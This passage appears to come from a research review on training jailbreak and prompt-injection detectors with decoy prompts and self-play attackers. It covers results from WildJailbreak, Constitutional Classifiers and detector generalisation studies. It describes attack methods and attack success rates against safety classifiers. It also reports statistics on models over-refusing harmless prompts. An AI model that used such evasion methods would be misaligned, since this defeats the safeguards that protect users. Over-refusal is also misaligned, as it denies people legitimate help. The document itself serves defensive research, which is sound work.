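Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, describe how they built WildJailbreak, the source of many of the disguised prompts in earlier experiments. They searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks that users had written, and used GPT-4 to identify the techniques. After merging duplicates, they had 5,688 distinct ones. A language model then applied combinations of these techniques to plain requests. The dataset has four parts:

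| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised | about 83,000 | 78,706 |

About half of the disguised prompts and exactly half of the plain ones are harmful, so knowing whether a prompt is disguised barely helps predict its label. The plain harmless prompts imitate XSTest and are meant to discourage the detector from using words and topics as shortcuts.

Decoys with alarming words cannot replace decoys written like jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues trained one chat model on only the harmful parts of WildJailbreak and another on all four parts. The first refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and the second refused 1.6%. On XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words but aren't written like jailbreaks, the two models refused 10.0% and 8.8%, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed most of the first model's over-refusal.

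Mistakes on disguised harmless prompts also seem to be concentrated in a minority of those prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each such prompt from a chat model that refused 17.5% of the time. The model refused all four times on about 9% of the prompts, which account for roughly half of all its refusals. If refusals were equally likely on every prompt, it would have refused all four times on about 0.1% of them.

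The method discards these prompts because it trains the model on its own helpful answers, and the model gave none here. Training a detector requires only labels, so its developers could keep the prompts. They may be the most valuable decoys in the collection, but some may be mislabelled harmful requests.

### Decoys that the attacker writes

A detector learns less from a fixed set of decoys as training goes on, just as it does from a fixed set of attacks, even if it still raises false alarms on other harmless prompts. An attacker can search for those remaining mistakes if its reward is symmetric, so that causing a false alarm earns as much as getting an attack past the detector. On a benign seed, the attacker earns the reward when its rewrite still makes the same harmless request but the detector flags it. With a graded reward, it also earns something for a rewrite that only brings the detector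 closer to flagging it.

As the detector learns to pass these rewrites, they stop earning the attacker a reward, and it has to find something else that causes a false alarm. The decoys therefore follow the detector's current mistakes. InjecGuard's decoys also come from the detector's mistakes, but Li and Liu look for those mistakes only once, so their decoys do not address any new mistakes that retraining introduces.

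*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) specifies a symmetric reward for a system whose defender is a chat model. The attacker succeeds if the defender answers a harmful seed unsafely or refuses a benign one. The attackers in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and AdvGame also have a reason to provoke refusals of harmless requests.

A symmetric reward alone would let the attacker cause the same false alarm over and over. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by sorting rewrites into 120 cells, formed from 12 categories of risk and 10 styles of disguise. The attacker earns a bonus for using cells that are rare among its past successes:

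bonus = increase in variety from this rewrite / largest increase that any one rewrite could give.

Variety here is the entropy of the distribution over cells, which is highest when all cells are equally common. Dividing by the largest possible increase keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive of past successes grows. The attacker gets the full bonus if the rewrite succeeds and half if it fails. However, the attacker names its own cell, so it could in principle claim a rare one without changing much. Yu and colleagues try to limit this with initial training on examples, and they audit the labels afterwards.

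They also reuse past successes, which by their definition should include decoys that caused a refusal. For each one, the system estimates the chance that it still works as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

where s counts its successes and f its failures, and both counts shrink by 10% every round. A new entry has one success and no failures, so its estimate is 67%. If it fails in each of the next two rounds, the estimate drops to 49% and then 38%, and the system removes it. One good answer from the chat model is not enough to retire a decoy, which makes sense because the model may have answered well by luck. A detector usually gives the same score to the same prompt, so it has less need of this precaution.

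Qi and colleagues achieve the symmetry through selection. Their reward, as written, covers only harmful requests, but they also search for false alarms on benign seeds, trying up to 20 rewrites per seed. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of such rewrites, independently of one another, 20 tries would find a false alarm for about 18% of seeds, compared with 1% for a fixed set with one rewrite per seed. In practice, rewrites of the same seed are correlated, so the gain is probably smaller.

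The attacker still limits what a detector can learn from these decoys. Qi and colleagues admit a strategy to the pool only if it works on harmful requests, so the decoys have disguises that real attacks might use. That helps break the link between disguise and label. But people also write strange harmless prompts, such as rules for a board game or long instructions for formatting a contract, and an attacker may never produce anything similar.

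### When a decoy is really an attack

Rewarding the attacker for false alarms makes its rewrites of benign seeds more likely to become harmful, because making them harmful may be the easiest way to get them flagged. A question about storing cleaning products safely could become a question about hurting somebody with them and still be labeled "benign".

A low rate of such drift can still produce many bad labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewrites of benign seeds have become harmful. The detector flags 19 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, which is about 29. Of these 48 apparent false alarms, 40% are harmful. A check that removed 90% of the harmful rewrites would lower that share to about 6%. As with rewrites of harmful seeds, the problem gets worse as the detector improves.

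Wrong labels do more damage when they are concentrated on one subject. Suppose a detector is trained on 1,000 correctly labelled attacks and 1,000 decoys labelled benign, 50 of which are really harmful. If those 50 resemble the attacks as a whole, about 5% of the disguised harmful prompts have the wrong label, and a detector that learned these proportions would still give a typical attack about a 95% probability of being harmful. But if all 50 concern one subject with only 30 correctly labelled attacks, the detector would give attacks on that subject a 37.5% probability and let them through at a 50% threshold. An attacker that repeats whatever earns a reward could easily produce such a cluster.

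Some prompts have no clearly correct label. A question about the weaknesses of a common door lock could come from a locksmith, a worried tenant or a burglar. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) argue that settling too early on one reading of an ambiguous prompt leads to false refusals or missed harms. Their detector writes out the strongest harmless reading and the strongest harmful one before choosing between them. Annotators could do the same for decoys, and developers could leave out the prompts on which annotators disagree.

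The right label also depends on what the detector is meant to detect. Li and Liu include 450 prompts from a copy of XSTest in their benign training data, although only 250 of XSTest's prompts are harmless. This is reasonable for an injection detector, because a plainly worded harmful question contains no injected instructions. For a jailbreak detector, it would be an error to label the 200 harmful prompts as benign.

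Developers use three main checks on decoys, and there is little evidence about how often any of them fails.

Qi and colleagues check intent with Gemma, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, but give no error rate for these checks. Jiang and colleagues remove disguised attacks that have gone off topic or become too low in risk. Decoys need the opposite test for risk, one that removes any that have become harmful.

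Qi and colleagues tested attacks on detectors using GPT-4o to judge whether each rewrite had kept its harmful intent, then repeated the judgments with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measured attack success rates changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This is reassuring about the totals, but the two models could disagree on individual prompts in ways that cancel out, or make the same mistakes. The comparison also covered only harmful seeds, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge would notice that a harmless request had become dangerous.

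Li and Liu reviewed all 339 NotInject sentences by hand after a language model had checked them. For the training decoys, they describe only the language model's check. They generated 1,000 training decoys but list 762 in the final training data. If the check removed the rest, it rejected almost a quarter, which would suggest that the generator often wrote sentences that were not clearly harmless or that the check was strict.

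Reviewing every decoy by hand would be too slow for many rounds of self-play, but reviewers can use a random sample to bound the error rate. If they check 300 decoys and find none that are harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. They should sample from the decoys that fooled the detector and passed the intent check, because that selection concentrates labelling errors. It would also help to label the training and test prompts with different models, much as *Peer Pressure* uses different judges for training and evaluation. If one model labelled both sets, a kind of harm it failed to recognise could be labelled benign in both.

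## What do decoys do to the true and false positive rates?

Decoys lower the FPR, often by a lot, but they usually lower the TPR somewhat too. Raising the detector's threshold also lowers both rates and requires no extra training, so decoys are worth making only if they work better than a higher threshold. Most of the published experiments clearly show the fall in the FPR but do not test whether decoys work better than a higher threshold.

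### Training the same detector without decoys

The most direct evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained two reduced versions of their detector. For the first, the attacker disguised only harmful prompts, so the detector saw benign prompts only in their plain form. The second was trained without benign prompts. The researchers measured false alarms on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and on the benign prompts of JailbreakBench, which they use to test for over-refusal.

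| Training | FPR on PIQA | FPR on JailbreakBench's benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| No decoys | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| No benign prompts | 41.8% | 75.0% |

Without decoys, the detector flagged about fifteen times as many PIQA questions as with them, and twice as many of JailbreakBench's benign prompts. Even with decoys, it flagged a fifth of those JailbreakBench prompts.

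The TPR also rose in both reduced versions. Its average can have risen by at most 5 points on the nine collections of harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues use for their main results, because the full system already averaged 95.0% there. As a rough illustration, if PIQA's questions were typical of a service's traffic, which they are not, a million prompts including 1,000 attacks would produce about 173,000 extra false alarms and at most 50 extra detected attacks.

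The PIQA result is odd because questions about household tasks have no disguise, so a detector that had only learned to flag disguises should not have flagged them. One possible explanation is that the test prompts include the answer choices, so they look different from the plain benign prompts in training. Decoys may have been the only training examples from which the detector could learn that an unfamiliar format can be harmless.

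The detector may simply have become more likely to flag any prompt. Each training round normally has 50 harmful examples and 450 benign ones, including 225 decoys. If the decoys were removed without being replaced, the harmful share rose from 10% to 18%, and a detector trained on a larger share of harmful examples gives every prompt a higher probability of being harmful. Qi and colleagues don't make clear whether they added other benign prompts in place of the decoys, but they suggest that the higher TPR "may reflect conservative filtering rather than better intent recognition".

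Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found a similar trade-off with a different kind of decoy. Their method uses decoy requests that resemble the original request to check whether a chat model's answer fulfils the original. When they replaced 40% of the words in these decoys, one judge model recognised 53.0% of the successful jailbreaks in HarmBench instead of 38.6%, but its false positive rate rose from 4.8% to 6.7%.

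### Moving along the curve or lifting it

Suppose a detector trained without decoys has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 18%, and the same detector trained with decoys has a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 2%. A tester could raise the first detector's threshold until its FPR was also 2% and then compare the TPRs. Any of these results would be consistent with the original figures:

| TPR at an FPR of 2%, without decoys | TPR at an FPR of 2%, with decoys | Effect of the decoys |
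|---|---|---|
| 93% | 93% | The same as raising the threshold |
| 75% | 93% | 18 points more of the attacks caught |
| 96% | 93% | 3 points fewer of the attacks caught |

In the first case, training with decoys only moved the detector along its ROC curve. In the second, it raised the curve. In the third, the decoys made the detector worse than it would have been if the developers had left them out and adjusted the threshold.

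Qi and colleagues' ablation gives only one operating point for each version, so it can't distinguish these cases. Their detector outputs "safe" or "unsafe", but the probability it assigns to "unsafe" could serve as a score. Anyone with the three versions could therefore draw the curves without retraining them.

There is some theory to suggest when decoys should lift the curve. Let f be the form of a prompt (plain or disguised) and q the request inside it, and let H and B be the numbers of harmful and benign training examples with form f. A detector that has learned the proportions in its training data perfectly gives the prompt these odds of being harmful:

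odds = (H / B) × P(q | harmful, f) / P(q | benign, f).

The first factor depends only on how many examples of each kind the developers include. The second factor measures how much more common the request is among harmful prompts of that form than among benign ones.

If the developers double the number of benign examples of every form and change nothing else, every prompt's odds halve. The ROC curve stays the same because the order of the scores does, so moving the threshold would have the same effect. But decoys change H / B only for disguised prompts, which can change the order.

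For example, suppose that training has 1,000 disguised attacks, 10 disguised harmless prompts, and equal numbers of plain harmful and plain harmless prompts. A disguised request for a bread recipe might have a second factor of 1/50, because such requests are much rarer among attacks than among harmless prompts. Its odds of being harmful are then 100 × 1/50 = 2, a probability of 67%. A plainly worded request for help with a fraud might have a second factor of 1.5, which gives odds of 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Any threshold that lets the bread recipe through also lets the fraud through. After the developers add 990 decoys, the odds for the bread recipe fall to 1/50, a probability of about 2%, while the fraud stays at 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the detector now passes the bread recipe and flags the fraud.

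A real detector does not learn the proportions perfectly, and decoys may also push it to learn more about the request, which would improve the second factor. This improvement would raise the curve even on a test set where every prompt has a disguise. Without it, the curve on such a test set would not change, because the same change in H / B would apply to every prompt.

The result of an equal-FPR comparison therefore depends on which benign prompts testers use to set the FPR. If they use short, plain questions, a detector that flags every disguised prompt will look excellent, since it can catch the attacks without flagging any of the questions. Testers need to include harmless prompts in unusual forms, in roughly the proportion a service receives them, or else report results for plain and unusual prompts separately.

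A single pair of operating points is enough to compare two detectors when one has both a higher TPR and a lower FPR on the same prompts. No threshold on the worse detector can then match the better one, because raising a threshold to lower the FPR never raises the TPR. In Li and Liu's prompt-injection detector, the first 500 decoys raised the TPR while lowering the FPR on trigger-word sentences. Unless this came from chance differences between training runs, it is evidence of a better ROC curve, although the test sentences came from the same generator as the decoys.

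### Harmless categories in Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing detectors at the same false positive rate. It describes Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, which the exchange classifier later replaced.

The training data start from a "constitution", a set of written lists of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and producing the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, household products and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes requests unrelated to chemistry, even harmful ones such as planning a Ponzi scheme, because this detector is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

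A language model trained to be helpful without refusing anything writes prompts for each category and answers them. A second model removes accidental refusals. The developers then rewrite both the harmful and harmless examples in many styles, including those of known jailbreaks, so the harmless ones become decoys that can share an attack's topic, its form or both. They also add ordinary harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors.

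Another source is automated red teaming, in which a language model uses descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to write new attacks on the forbidden topics. The model follows instructions and is not trained against the detector, so the method is related to self-play but is not an example of it.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for any service to use.

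The developers then expanded the list of harmless categories, added more varied training data, and reset the thresholds. When they applied the new method to the prototype's own set of forbidden topics, the FPR on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. On a sample of the outsiders' attacks, the ASR was also lower than the prototype's 0.5%. An attack counted as a success if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Both error rates improved, which changing the threshold alone could not have achieved. However, the developers changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the decoys. The outsiders had also designed their attacks to get past the prototype and had never tried the new classifiers.

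Sharma and colleagues ran an ablation that better isolates the effect of the harmless categories. They retrained the chemical-weapons classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, but kept the pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers. Including the harmless-list examples improved robustness by "over 40%". It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement, but the effect is large either way.

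The way the developers choose thresholds matters here. For the main system, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms:

- an FPR of at most 5% on single-turn conversations from WildChat
- an increase of at most 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations
- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

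Sharma and colleagues suggest that the harmless-list examples helped because they taught the classifiers to recognise the kind of harmless prompt used to set the thresholds. Without this training, a classifier would give high scores to many of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts. The developers would have to raise its threshold to stay within the false positive limit, and more attacks would pass.

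Benign training lowered the true positive rate somewhat in Qi and colleagues' ablation, but decoys don't always have this effect. They tend to reduce the number of attacks caught at a fixed threshold, but can increase it at a fixed false positive rate because they allow a lower threshold. The second effect matters more for a service that sets its threshold by a limit on false alarms.

The ablation still does not isolate the effect of decoys in jailbreak form, because it removes every synthetic harmless example, whether plain or disguised, near the forbidden topic or far from it. Sharma and colleagues also left out one group of categories at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, or harmless requests outside chemistry. Each omission made both classifiers worse, especially the one that reads answers, but no single group mattered most for both. The harmless prompts closest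 to the forbidden topic were therefore not enough on their own.

The final system for blocking chemical-weapons jailbreaks cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to under 5%. An attack counted as successful if it got a detailed answer to the forbidden question. Some of the attacks used techniques kept out of the training data. The system also refused about 19 more of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

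False alarms were more common on topics close to the forbidden one. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat that the chat model had not refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The training data already included plenty of harmless chemistry, so more of it might not help much with these questions. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on them at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the necessary chemistry knowledge.

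### When the best decoys have the worst labels

Automated red teaming improved the version of the classifiers that outsiders attacked, but Sharma and colleagues left its data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers. Preliminary experiments had shown that its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories, which made the labels noisy. They recommend checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, and that benign examples are not too close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

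That advice is hard to reconcile with the purpose of decoys, because the detector learns most from the ones closest to the boundary. The problem should be worse in self-play, where the attacker can earn a reward for causing false alarms, than in Anthropic's pipeline, which offers no such reward.

Anthropic's preliminary experiments also suggest a partial solution. The developers identified harmless topics that a classifier wrongly flagged, added them to the harmless list, and trained again, which reduced false alarms. Like a symmetric attacker, this method targets the detector's current mistakes, but it works with whole categories that a person can read and approve. A developer could approve "the chemistry of fireworks" once, but would need to check an attacker's rewrites one by one. The method is less precise, because a category doesn't identify the particular wording that caused the false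 alarm.

### What an F1 score hides

Another ablation concerns WildGuard, the open safety classifier that several of the self-play studies use as a judge. Its training data come from four sources, each with harmful and benign prompts. According to *WildGuard* (2024), removing the adversarial part, which consists of disguised prompts, lowered the F1 score on disguised test prompts by more than 8.4 points. Removing prompts from real conversations lowered it by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of such conversations.

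These results support training on disguised prompts, but they don't show what the benign ones contributed, because the ablation removed disguised attacks and decoys together. The F1 score also mixes the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

On a hypothetical test set that is half harmful, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has an F1 of 90%. Its F1 falls to about 82% if its TPR falls to 76% or its FPR rises to 30%, with the other rate unchanged. An 8-point drop in F1 could therefore come from missing more attacks or from tripling the false alarms.

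The second possibility would matter much more to a service that receives few attacks. F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set, and at 50% the same false positive rate lowers F1 far less than it would on real traffic. The WildGuard ablation is therefore good evidence that the training set should include disguised prompts of some kind, but weak evidence about decoys.

### A cleaner experiment on a chat model

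*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* has a better-controlled comparison, though with chat models. The researchers took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from the model they were about to train. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers set aside prompts that always or never produced harmful answers, which left 2,388 prompts for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 2,488 for a 3-billion-parameter model. They then trained each model to answer its remaining prompts with one of its own safe answers.

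They trained one version on the hardest half of these attacks, meaning those that had most often drawn a harmful answer, and another on a random half. They then repeated both with decoys, placing one harmless prompt in jailbreak form after each attack. The attacks and their order stayed the same, so only the decoys differed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, with ASR as the share of attacks that drew an answer judged harmful:

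| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusals, disguised harmless prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks with decoys | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Random attacks with decoys | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The decoys removed a large part of the over-refusal but raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 points. Even the better of the two versions with decoys refused 30% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 22.4% before any of this training. The smaller model showed the same pattern. After training on the hardest attacks alone, it refused 90.0% of disguised harmless prompts. Decoys reduced this to 66.2%, while the attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 3.4%.

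The decoys also reduced refusals of plain harmless prompts by more than half, even though the decoys were not plain. This resembles the PIQA result. Training on attacks alone seems to make a model more likely to refuse both plain and disguised prompts, and decoys counteract both effects.

These chat models have no threshold to adjust, so they can't be compared directly at the same refusal rate. As a crude substitute, a service could send a random share of its prompts to the original model and the rest to the model trained only on attacks, and it could get any ASR between theirs by changing the share. Training with decoys should at least do better than this random mix.

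On WildJailbreak, training with decoys leads to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than mixing two models to reach the same ASR. Sending 68% of prompts to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest attacks without decoys, and the rest to the original model, would give an ASR of 5.1%, the same as the version trained with decoys. The mixture would refuse 64% of disguised harmless prompts, while the version with decoys refuses 49%. In the other three comparisons (random attacks on the same model, and both kinds of attack on the smaller one), the version with decoys also refuses fewer of these prompts, by 15 to 17 percentage points.

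On WildGuardMix, a different collection, the advantage of decoys disappears. For the larger model trained on the hardest attacks, the decoy version refused 51.2% of disguised harmless prompts, while a mixture with the same ASR would refuse about 26%. The version trained on random attacks with decoys was worse than the original model on both measures, with an ASR of 4.4% against 3.2% and a refusal rate of 39.8% against 20.2%. On the smaller model, decoys and mixtures performed about equally well.

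The attacks and decoys used in training both came from WildJailbreak, so the decoys may have taught the models to recognise harmless prompts in that collection's style more than harmless prompts in general. The WildGuardMix attacks rarely worked on the larger model even before this training, so no training could lower its ASR much, and small differences in its ASR are unreliable. The difference in refusals is too large to dismiss as unreliable.

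### How many decoys for each attack?

Published ratios of decoys to attacks vary widely. Qi and colleagues use nine decoys for every disguised attack, while WildJailbreak and *Self-Mined Hardness* use about one. All three reduced false alarms, but their results don't identify a best ratio because the studies differ in almost everything else.

The overall ratio of benign to harmful training examples may matter less than it seems. By the odds formula above, a detector trained on nine benign examples for every harmful one gives a 10% probability of harm to a prompt that it would put at 50% after balanced training. If the kinds of benign examples are the same in both cases, a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold from 50% to 10%.

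If the share of prompts that are harmful differs between disguised and plain prompts, changing the detector's threshold can't correct for it. Changing the threshold also can't make up for a lack of variety in the decoys, since 1,000 copies of the same decoy wouldn't help the detector recognize other harmless prompts any better than one copy would.

Decoys also take up room that could go to attacks. Each of Qi and colleagues' rounds has 225 decoys and 25 disguised attacks, so halving the decoys would make room for more than five times as many disguised attacks. Whether that would help depends on whether the detector is short of attacks or of harmless prompts to compare them with. Their ablation doesn't answer this, because it removes all the decoys instead of reducing their number.

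When Li and Liu added decoys beyond the first 500, each increase lowered both the false positive rate and the true positive rate of their injection detector. They compared the versions without matching their operating points, so the later decoys may only have had the same effect as raising the threshold, or the detector may have begun to learn that trigger words are a sign of harmlessness.

The right number of decoys probably also depends on how difficult the attacks are. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, the larger model refused 49.0% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts after training on the hardest attacks and 30.0% after training on random ones, even though the decoys and their positions were the same in both versions. The researchers had selected the attacks by difficulty, but not the decoys. Self-play makes attacks harder from round to round, so a number of decoys that is enough at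 the start may be too small later, unless the attacker also finds harder decoys.

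## Do the detectors catch attacks they were not trained on?

How many attacks a detector catches depends on how closely they resemble the ones in its training data. An "unseen" attack may be a new phrasing of a known trick, or it may be one that somebody has designed against this particular detector. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested detectors on altered versions of attacks they had trained on, and Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, left whole datasets out of training. Three of the studies already described also ran tests of this kind. From roughly the easiest to the hardest, the tests are:

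| Test | What is new to the detector | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | The request or phrasing, in a known disguise | Peng and colleagues; *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* |
| Mutations and combinations | A known disguise, altered or joined to another | Peng and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| Excluded family | The kind of disguise | Qi and colleagues; Piet and colleagues |
| Excluded dataset | The source of the prompts | Fomin; *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* |
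| Later date | Whatever people send after training | Piet and colleagues; *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* |
| Adaptive attack | Attacks revised in response to the detector | Qi and colleagues |

The order is only approximate, because a dataset excluded from training can still contain familiar attacks, and many attacks that appear after training repeat old ones.

### Variants of a known attack

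When a new jailbreak appears, a service may have only a few examples for training its detector. Peng and colleagues took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, keeping the strategy but changing the harmful request. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open detector from Meta, on these imitations and an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat. They used it to screen prompts sent to three chat models. They counted an attack as successful if it passed the detector and a judge model classified the chat model's answer as harmful.

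The attack success rate fell by 99.6% of its original value on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on attacks that used altered versions of those strategies.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the detector on repeated copies of the single examples, the ASR over both kinds of test attack averaged about 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it averaged about 1.3%. The training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the variety of the examples.

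A set of text patterns that a language model wrote to match the known attacks also cut the attack success rate on the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions than the fine-tuned detector did.

After training, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been, and false alarms, measured by refusals of WildChat prompts, rose only slightly. However, the benign training prompts also came from WildChat, which they acknowledge probably helped. They added no decoys, so the detector may have learned to flag the disguises themselves. That shortcut would help it catch altered versions of the same attacks, but a test on WildChat might not reveal the extra false alarms.

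The labels were also unreliable. The paper describes no check that each imitation carried its intended request, and it reports that many did not. One was meant to ask for a weapon but instead asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household items.

More recent evidence supports training on imitations, this time with benign counterparts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a detector that the Chinese company Sangfor runs commercially. For each new threat, the system starts from at least 30 examples and generates about 4,000 training prompts, half of them benign. Three of the threats were new disguises, and for each one Sangfor also built a test set by reproducing a published attack of the same type that had not been used in training. Training on each disguise raised the detector's F1 score on the corresponding test set from 74.8% to 94.0%, from 88.6% to 98.0%, and from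 77.3% to 92.4%. The detector had therefore learned something about these disguises that was not specific to its training data.

### Attack families kept out of training

Qi and colleagues grouped attacks into families by the mechanism that makes them work, rather than by their wording, and set some families aside before training their detector by self-play. They kept those families out of the attacker's strategy pool, the trials that decide which strategies enter it, and the detector's training.

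To build the test set, they applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training, and kept only the rewrites that preserved the harmful intent. They tested every detector on this same fixed set. The ASR here is the share of these prompts that the detector labelled safe.

| Detector | ASR on excluded families |
|---|---|
| Early version, when the pool held 50 strategies | 54% |
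| End of training, pool fixed at 50 | 49% |
| End of training, growing pool without detector feedback | 38% |
| End of training, full system | 26% |

After further training against the same 50 strategies, the detector still missed about half of these unseen attacks. Training against a larger and more varied pool of strategies helped more, and letting the attacker learn from the current detector lowered the miss rate by another 12 points. This is some of the better evidence that self-play helps a detector catch attacks it has not seen.

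Despite the improvement, the final detector missed 26% of attacks from the excluded families, compared with an average of 5% on the nine collections of harmful prompts in the main tests. The FPRs of the separate versions are also missing here, so part of the decline in ASR may only reflect a tendency to flag more prompts overall.

The excluded families may not have been entirely new to the detector. The attacker collects strategies from public documents and online discussions, which may also describe those families. Qi and colleagues compared the test strategies with their training records, using a text-similarity filter and manual review, and removed any that matched, but a related strategy could have passed both checks. The detector also started from Qwen3Guard, whose original training might have included similar attacks. Qi and colleagues say that "unseen" means only that the attacks were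 excluded from their own training pipeline.

Prior exposure through Qwen3Guard cannot easily explain the differences in the table, because every version started from it. Leakage from public sources could explain part of the gap between the version with a fixed pool and those with a growing one. It is less likely to explain the last 12 points, since both versions with a growing pool collected strategies from public sources.

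### Datasets kept out of training

Researchers often test a detector on prompts held back from the same datasets that supplied its training prompts. Fomin compared this practice with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a detector on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats the process until each dataset has been left out once.

His detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a chat model's internal activations. He used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly worded harmful requests and benign text. He merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 to exclude one at a time.

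The probe on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests on a dataset excluded from training. The probability that a random benign prompt scored higher than a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four chat models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

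Part of this drop could come from combining scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell on each of the six datasets with official test splits, by 1.2 to 25.4 points, when the whole dataset was left out of training. An unfamiliar source can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. On the Enron collection of business emails, all of them benign, the FPR rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the collection was left out. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

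Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, which a separate classifier could do with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful and five are entirely benign, so for these 11, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. Decoys are meant to block a similar shortcut, but here the misleading cue can be any feature of a dataset, such as the layout of an email.

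To look for such cues, he broke the activations into features that are meant to be easier to interpret, and checked how each feature's weight in the probe changed when a dataset was missing:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets).

If a feature had a weight of 2 when the probe was trained on all datasets and 0.06 when one was left out, its retention would be 3%. Such a feature is useful mainly because that dataset is in the training data. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 had a retention of 50% or less. In the probe for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 22 of 50 did.

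This does not prove that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. The gap was also present on datasets that contain both labels, where recognising the source reveals less about the label. When Fomin removed the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on excluded datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap with information about its harmfulness, so it may be difficult to remove one without damaging the other. None of the seven standard remedies he tried came close to closing the gap.

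Self-play can have this problem too. In Qi and colleagues' training data, every harmful seed comes from WildJailbreak and every benign seed from OR-Bench. The attacker rewrites prompts from both sources, which may hide some differences in style, but half the training examples keep their original wording. A detector could therefore learn to tell the two datasets apart instead of judging intent.

Their test results suggest that it learned more than this. Its average TPR of 95% comes from nine datasets that supplied no seeds for self-play, so it already measures performance on datasets excluded from at least this stage of training. A detector that relied mainly on the style of WildJailbreak would probably not have done so well. Fomin's probes are also much simpler than a fully fine-tuned language model, so the gap he found may differ in size for such a model.

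Leave-one-dataset-out testing would be useful in studies of self-play, but each excluded dataset would require another complete run of the game, which takes much longer than the minutes needed to train a linear probe.

### Attacks from a later date

Excluding a dataset simulates a change in the kinds of prompts a detector receives. Piet and colleagues studied change over time more directly, using jailbreaks and benign prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on only the first month had a TPR of 95.8% over the rest of the period, with the FPR fixed at 0.1%. Weekly retraining raised the TPR to 99.7%.

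The retrained detector needed no human labels after the first month. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. Training on correct labels instead gave the same true positive rate.

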